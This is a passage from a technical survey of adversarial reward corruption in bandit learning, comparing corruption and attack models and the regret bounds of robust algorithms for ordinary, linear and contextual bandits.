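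Statistical tests require fewer resources than checks but offer less protection. A learner can test whether an arm's rewards look like draws from one fixed distribution, which may expose an attack that begins with large changes and continues with small ones. The test can't expose the attacker described earlier, which deletes each click on A with a fixed probability, because A's record then looks like a worse ad's record.

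### The two models compared

The table summarises the results for ordinary bandits without verification, up to constants and logarithms. U is Σ_i log T/Δ_i, the usual regret on genuine rewards. The numerical rows show only the part of the guarantee that depends on the adversary's budget.

| | Corruption model | Attack model |
|---|---|---|
| Known budget: unavoidable loss | C∞ | KC |
| Known budget: achievable regret | U + C∞ | U + KC |
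| Known budget: amount that forces linear regret | T | T/K |
| Known budget of 100, ten arms, a million rounds | 100 | 1,000 |
| Unknown budget: achievable regret | U + C∞ | √(KT) + KC² |
| Unknown budget: limit on any guarantee | at least C∞ | T^α + C^β requires β ≥ 1/α |
| Unknown budget: amount that forces linear regret | T | √(T/K), if regret without an attack is √(KT) |
| Unknown budget of 100, ten arms, a million rounds | 100 | 100,000 |

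## Does the gap persist when arms share information?

The learner in an ordinary bandit problem treats its arms as unrelated, so it can discover that an attacker is hiding an arm's reward only by playing that arm more. But a platform with thousands of ads can expect similar ads to get similar click rates. A learner that uses these similarities learns about many arms from each observation, though a false observation can also mislead it about many arms. In the worst case, an attacker still does more damage than a committed adversary with the same budget, but the ratio of their damage is smaller than when arms are unrelated. In some individual problems, no attack with a small budget can succeed.

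### Linear bandits

A linear bandit describes each arm by a vector a of d known numbers, its features. The arm's mean reward is

a·θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_dθ_d,

where the weights θ are the same for all arms and unknown to the learner. An ad's features might record its size, its product category and whether it mentions a discount. A click on one discount ad is then evidence about all discount ads.

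The learner has to estimate d weights instead of K separate means. Without corruption, its regret can be of order √(dT log K) instead of √(KT). For 10,000 ads, 100 features and a million page views, these bounds are about 30,000 and 100,000, ignoring constants. If the set of arms is very large or infinite, the bound becomes d√T. An ordinary bandit is the special case where the arms are orthogonal, so each arm has its own feature and K = d.

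Liu and colleagues showed that in the worst linear problem with d features, a known budget adds regret of order √d·C∞ in the corruption model and order dC in the attack model. No algorithm can improve either term by more than logarithmic factors. The table compares these terms with those for ordinary bandits, again ignoring constants.

| | Corruption model | Attack model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bandit with K arms | C∞ | KC |
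| The same with 100 arms and a budget of 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Worst linear problem with d features | √d·C∞ | dC |
| The same with 100 features and a budget of 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The attack term is the same in both cases because the linear problem where the attacker does the most damage is an ordinary bandit. The dC lower bound in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* uses d orthogonal arms, which share no information, and the learner suffers a loss of that order with probability at least one half.

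The committed adversary does the most damage in a different kind of problem, one with far more arms than features, so the √d ratio is between the worst cases of two different kinds of problem. In a problem with d orthogonal arms, the ratio is still d.

### How a committed adversary exploits shared features

The √d·C∞ lower bound comes from work by Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020) on linear models that are slightly wrong. A simplified version shows where the √d factor comes from. Suppose a million arms have feature vectors of length 1, and the inner product of any two lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Such a set exists in 5,600 dimensions. Let θ be 0.5 times one arm's feature vector. That arm has a mean reward of 0.5, and the others have means between −0.05 and 0.05.

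These small means would normally lead the learner to the good arm. The adversary does not change the good arm, but it changes all of these means to 0, which uses at most 0.05 units of its budget per round. The learner then sees only zeros until it plays the good arm. After 500,000 rounds, the chance that it has done so is at most one half. If it hasn't, it has lost at least 225,000, while C∞ is at most 25,000.

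The adversary makes the same changes in every round and never reacts to the learner. A learner that ignored the features would avoid the factor √d, but its usual regret of order √(KT) would exceed the number of rounds.

### Randomised phased elimination

Liu and colleagues match both lower bounds with a single algorithm, randomised phased elimination. It works in epochs, each twice as long as the one before. In an epoch of m rounds it does the following:

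1. It computes a probability p(a) for each remaining arm, called a G-optimal design. This choice makes the learner's greatest uncertainty about any remaining arm as small as possible.
2. In every round it draws an arm independently from these probabilities.
3. It estimates θ from this epoch's rewards alone.
4. It drops every arm whose estimated mean is below the highest by more than 8√(d log(KT/δ)/m) + 2Z/m, where Z is √d·C∞ in the corruption model and dC in the attack model.

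The estimate in step 3 extends importance weighting to arms that share features. Let G be the sum of p(a)·aaᵀ over the remaining arms. When the learner plays arm a and observes reward r, it adds w(b,a)·r to its running total for arm b, where

w(b,a) = bᵀG⁻¹a.

At the end of the epoch, the learner divides the total by m. Without corruption, this gives an unbiased estimate of the mean. If the arms are orthogonal, w(b,a) is 1/p(b) when a = b and 0 otherwise, as in EXP3.

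Under the G-optimal design, no weight is larger than d, and the average of w(b,a)² over the draw is at most d, so the typical size of a weight is at most √d. In the corruption model, the adversary fixes its changes before the draw, so the typical size determines the damage. With its whole budget, it can move an arm's estimate by at most √d·C∞/m on average, and the random variation around this is no larger than ordinary sampling error. By contrast, an attacker can wait until the learner draws an arm with a weight of d, and can move the estimate by up to dC/m.

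With 100 features, an epoch of 100,000 rounds and a budget of 1,000, the committed adversary can move an estimate by at most 0.1 and the attacker by at most 1. If the 100 arms are orthogonal, each observation has weight 100 for the arm drawn and 0 for the rest. The average weight is then 1, so the committed adversary can move an estimate by only 0.01, which is why ordinary bandits have no factor of √d.

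After each epoch, the remaining arms are close enough to the best one that errors due to the adversary add only order Z to the next epoch's regret. There are about log₂ T epochs, so total regret is of order √(dT log(KT/δ)) + Z log T.

### Why fixed pull counts give a worse bound

The elimination algorithm in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* uses a similar design but plays each arm a preset number of times per epoch. If it plays them in a fixed order, it is deterministic and can lose order dC∞, because the adversary can predict when a heavily weighted observation is coming.

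Randomised phased elimination draws arms in the same proportions on average, but nobody can predict the next draw. With 100 features, this reduces the corruption term from 100C∞ to 10C∞.

A deterministic learner can still do well if the corruption is spread evenly across rounds. Liu and colleagues show that corruption adds regret of order √d·C_sq to a deterministic algorithm from 2021, where C_sq is the earlier measure based on squared changes. If every observed reward is off by the same amount, C_sq equals C, and even an attacker who sees the choice adds only order √d·C. To add regret of order dC, the attacker must concentrate its budget on a small share of the rounds.

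### Uncertainty weighting

A learner doesn't need to randomise to reach the best possible attack term. The elimination algorithm with fixed pull counts has an attack term of order d^(3/2)·C. He and colleagues (2022) reduced this to dC with CW-OFUL, an optimistic algorithm similar to UCB. Di and Gu describe its main idea as weighting each observation according to its uncertainty.

CW-OFUL estimates θ by weighted least squares. Let u(a) be the learner's current uncertainty about arm a, which in an ordinary bandit shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n plays at full weight. A new observation of arm a gets weight

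min(1, α/u(a)),

so the less the learner knows about an arm, the less it trusts a single result from it. A false change of size c then moves the estimate of any arm b by at most α·|c|·u(b). All the attacker's changes together move it by at most αC·u(b).

The usual confidence radius for arm b is about √d·u(b). Setting α to √d/C makes the attacker's contribution no larger than that radius, so the best arm's true mean stays inside its interval.

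The learner pays for this protection by learning more slowly about unfamiliar arms. Over the whole run, the sum of each observation's weight times u(a)² is at most of order d log T. When the weight is below 1, this product is α·u(a), so the uncertainties in those rounds add up to at most order d log T/α. Each such round loses at most about √d·u(a), which gives a total of

√d·(d log T)/α = dC log T.

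For 100 orthogonal arms and an attack budget of 1,000, α is 0.01. If the least-squares estimate starts with the equivalent of one artificial observation per arm, the first real observation of an arm gets a weight of 0.01, and new observations get full weight only after about 20,000 plays of that arm.

CW-OFUL is deterministic, so its bound in the corruption model is dC∞ rather than √d·C∞. It also needs to know the budget. When the budget is unknown, the two models again differ sharply. Liu and colleagues point to a general method by Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2022) that removes the need to know C∞ but adds a factor of log T. No such method can exist for C, because the trade-off between regret without an attack and the attack term also holds in linear bandits.

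### When the linear model is wrong

The attack budget also helps to analyse errors that involve no adversary. If click rates are only roughly linear in an ad's features, the difference between the true rate and the linear prediction acts like a planned change to the ad's reward.

Liu and colleagues study models that are accurate for good arms and less so for bad ones, so that the error for each arm is at most ρ times its gap. Because C counts only the arms the learner plays, it is at most ρ times the regret R. Up to constants and logarithms, an attack-model guarantee then gives

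R ≤ d√T + dρR.

If dρ is at most 1/2, R is at most 2d√T, so the model's errors at most double the regret bound. The same argument fails with C∞ because it adds up the error for the worst-modelled arm in every round, so it grows in proportion to T.

This approach requires ρ to be at most of order 1/(d log T). The same paper gives a specialised algorithm that tolerates ρ up to order 1/√d, and proves that sublinear regret is impossible if ρ exceeds 1/√d by more than a logarithmic factor.

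### When the clean rewards are adversarial too

In an adversarial linear bandit, an adversary may choose new weights θ_t in every round in response to the learner's past choices. A second adversary then falsifies the observed rewards. The learner may not be able to treat these false rewards as another change in θ_t, even though its algorithm can already handle such changes.

This fails because there may be no weights θ that produce the false rewards. In the earlier example with features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), the second and third means always add up to four times the first. If the attacker lowers only the first arm's reward by 0.5, this relation breaks, so no θ can produce the new means. Even if suitable weights existed, the learner would have low regret on the false rewards, whereas regret here is measured on the clean rewards. EXP3 fails under attack for the same reason.

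Liu and colleagues gave the first bounds for this problem that grow only linearly with C or C∞. In the corruption model, their algorithm has regret of order d√T + √d·C∞, the same as when θ is fixed. It adds a bonus to an arm's estimated reward whenever the learner's uncertainty in some direction reaches a new high, much as ExpRb does whenever an arm's probability reaches a new low. In the attack model, their bound is √(d³T) + dC, and they left open whether the first term could be reduced to d√T.

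### How per-arm radii limit an attack

Di and Gu answered this question in October 2026 with an algorithm called CRW-FTRL. Like EXP3, it belongs to the follow-the-regularised-leader family, whose algorithms choose the probabilities that maximise the estimated total reward plus a term that keeps the probabilities spread out.

With standard importance weighting, the effect of a false reward on arm i's estimate depends on two uncertainties, one for arm i and one for the arm j that the learner drew. The attacker exploits the second by waiting for a rarely drawn arm, which can raise the effect to 1/p. CRW-FTRL removes this second factor. It gives each arm a radius r_i, which is at least 1 and never decreases, and uses the weight

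k(i,j) = x_iᵀG⁻¹x_j / r_j,

where x_i is a rescaled version of arm i's features and G is now the sum of (p_l/r_l)·x_l x_lᵀ over all arms l. Because the radii appear in G as well, the estimate is still right on average when there is no attack. The algorithm chooses the radii so that x_iᵀG⁻¹x_i is at most r_i² for every arm. It follows that

|k(i,j)| ≤ r_i·r_j/r_j = r_i,

whichever arm j the learner draws.

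An arm's radius r_i can still be large when its probability p_i is small. For orthogonal arms, r_i must be at least 1/p_i, so the attacker can move the estimate a long way. But the learner now knows in advance a limit on this movement for each arm, and can compensate for it. A final adjustment to the estimates raises the limit to 3r_i per unit of budget. Since radii never decrease, an attack with budget C can move arm i's total by at most 3C times its final radius.

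CRW-FTRL gives each arm a credit of α·r_i, where α is 3C plus an allowance for sampling error. The credit offsets the damage to the best arm's estimate, no matter how the attacker uses its budget.

Bad arms get credits too, which makes them look better than they are. When an arm's radius grows, this adds a loss of at most order α times the growth times the learner's probability of playing that arm. The algorithm chooses radii and probabilities together so that these losses add up to order α·d·log(dT) over the run. The attack contributes 3C to α, so it adds order dC to the regret, up to logarithms. For K arms, the full bound is √(dT log K) + dC.

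With 100 features and a million rounds, the earlier leading term √(d³T) equals the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. The new term d√T is 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. For general action sets, which may contain infinitely many arms, Di and Gu obtain it by running CRW-FTRL on a fine grid of arms. That grid could need about 10^630 points here, so the result establishes the best possible regret but doesn't provide a usable algorithm.

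Even with few arms, each round requires solving a difficult optimisation problem, and the paper gives no efficient method for solving it. The efficient alternative by Liu and colleagues has a much larger bound, of order d³√T + d^(5/2)·C. CRW-FTRL also needs to know the attack budget.

According to the paper's statement on AI use, the language models Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the core algorithm and main proof strategy, and worked out the detailed derivations. Di and Gu say they audited the proofs, but the result is too recent to have had much independent scrutiny.

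### Some linear problems resist cheap attacks

The dC lower bound is for the worst case, and in other problems the shared weights can make an attack harder. Wang and colleagues give an exact test for whether an attacker can steer any learner with sublinear regret to a chosen target arm with total corruption that grows more slowly than T. The attacker can do this if and only if there are false weights, within the allowed size, that leave the target's mean unchanged and make the target better than every other arm by some margin ε > 0.

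For orthogonal arms, such weights always exist.

In the three-arm example, the attacker couldn't promote the target arm, which has features (0, 1). If we remove the arm (−1, 2), the attacker can promote the target. The false weights (−2, 1) keep the target's mean at 1 and lower the mean of the arm (1, 2) from 3 to 0.

A bandit problem with a single feature can be impossible to attack successfully with little total corruption. Suppose the two arms have features 1 and 0.5 and the true weight is 1, so their means are 1 and 0.5. The attacker wants the learner to play the second arm, but the learner can infer from that arm's genuine rewards that the weight is 1 and the first arm is therefore better.

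If we ignore noise, false rewards with a total size of C can move LinUCB's least-squares estimate of the weight here by at most 4C/t after t rounds. The second arm looks better only if the estimate falls below 0, which requires a shift of 1. By this estimate, the attack works for at most 4C rounds and adds at most 2C to the learner's regret. LinUCB doesn't need to know the budget for this, but the general limits on learners that don't know the budget still hold, because they concern guarantees that must cover every problem.

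When an attack is possible, the attacker doesn't need to know θ. Wang and colleagues describe a method that first collects rewards from the target arm to test whether the attack can work, then lowers the rewards of the other arms. It succeeds with sublinear total corruption against both LinUCB and the elimination algorithm from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. This doesn't contradict that algorithm's guarantee, since a sublinear total can still exceed the corruption the algorithm can withstand.

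### Contextual bandits

In a contextual bandit, the available arms or their features change from round to round, for example because each visitor to a web page is different. This variety can protect the learner. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* shows that if the contexts are diverse enough, a greedy learner, which always plays the arm with the highest estimated reward, has a near-optimal attack term in its regret without knowing the budget or exploring deliberately. Whichever arm it plays, the changing features give it information about all the weights, so an attacker can't cut off this information by making one arm look bad.

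Without such an assumption, contextual results are easy to miscompare because the papers use different adversaries. Di and Gu classify a 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues under the corruption model and one by Ding and colleagues (2022) under the attack model. The bounds in both papers have corruption terms that grow with a power of T. CW-OFUL's bound of d√T + dC holds for contextual bandits in the attack model. Foster and colleagues (2020) and Takemura and colleagues (2021) give bounds of order d√T + √d·C_sq. Their corruption term has a factor of √d instead of CW-OFUL's d, but C_sq can be much larger than C when a few rewards are badly wrong.

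"Best of both worlds" algorithms aim to do well on both random and adversarial rewards. Liu and colleagues note that several papers on these algorithms use "corruption" to mean only a change in θ, so an adversary can't alter one arm's reward independently of the others.

The term "linear contextual bandit" is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues point out that Garcelon and colleagues (2020) studied attacks on a version in which all arms share the visitor's features but each arm has its own weights. In that version, a false reward for one ad doesn't affect the estimates for the others, so correlations between arms can't block an attack.

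For contextual bandits with shared weights and arbitrary changes in the available arms, the size of the gap between the two models is unknown. In the attack model, the added regret is of order dC. In the corruption model, the best known lower bound on the added regret is √d·C∞ and the best known upper bound is dC∞. The upper bound follows from CW-OFUL because C never exceeds C∞. With 100 features and a budget of 1,000, a committed adversary might add as little as 10,000 to the regret or as much as 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.
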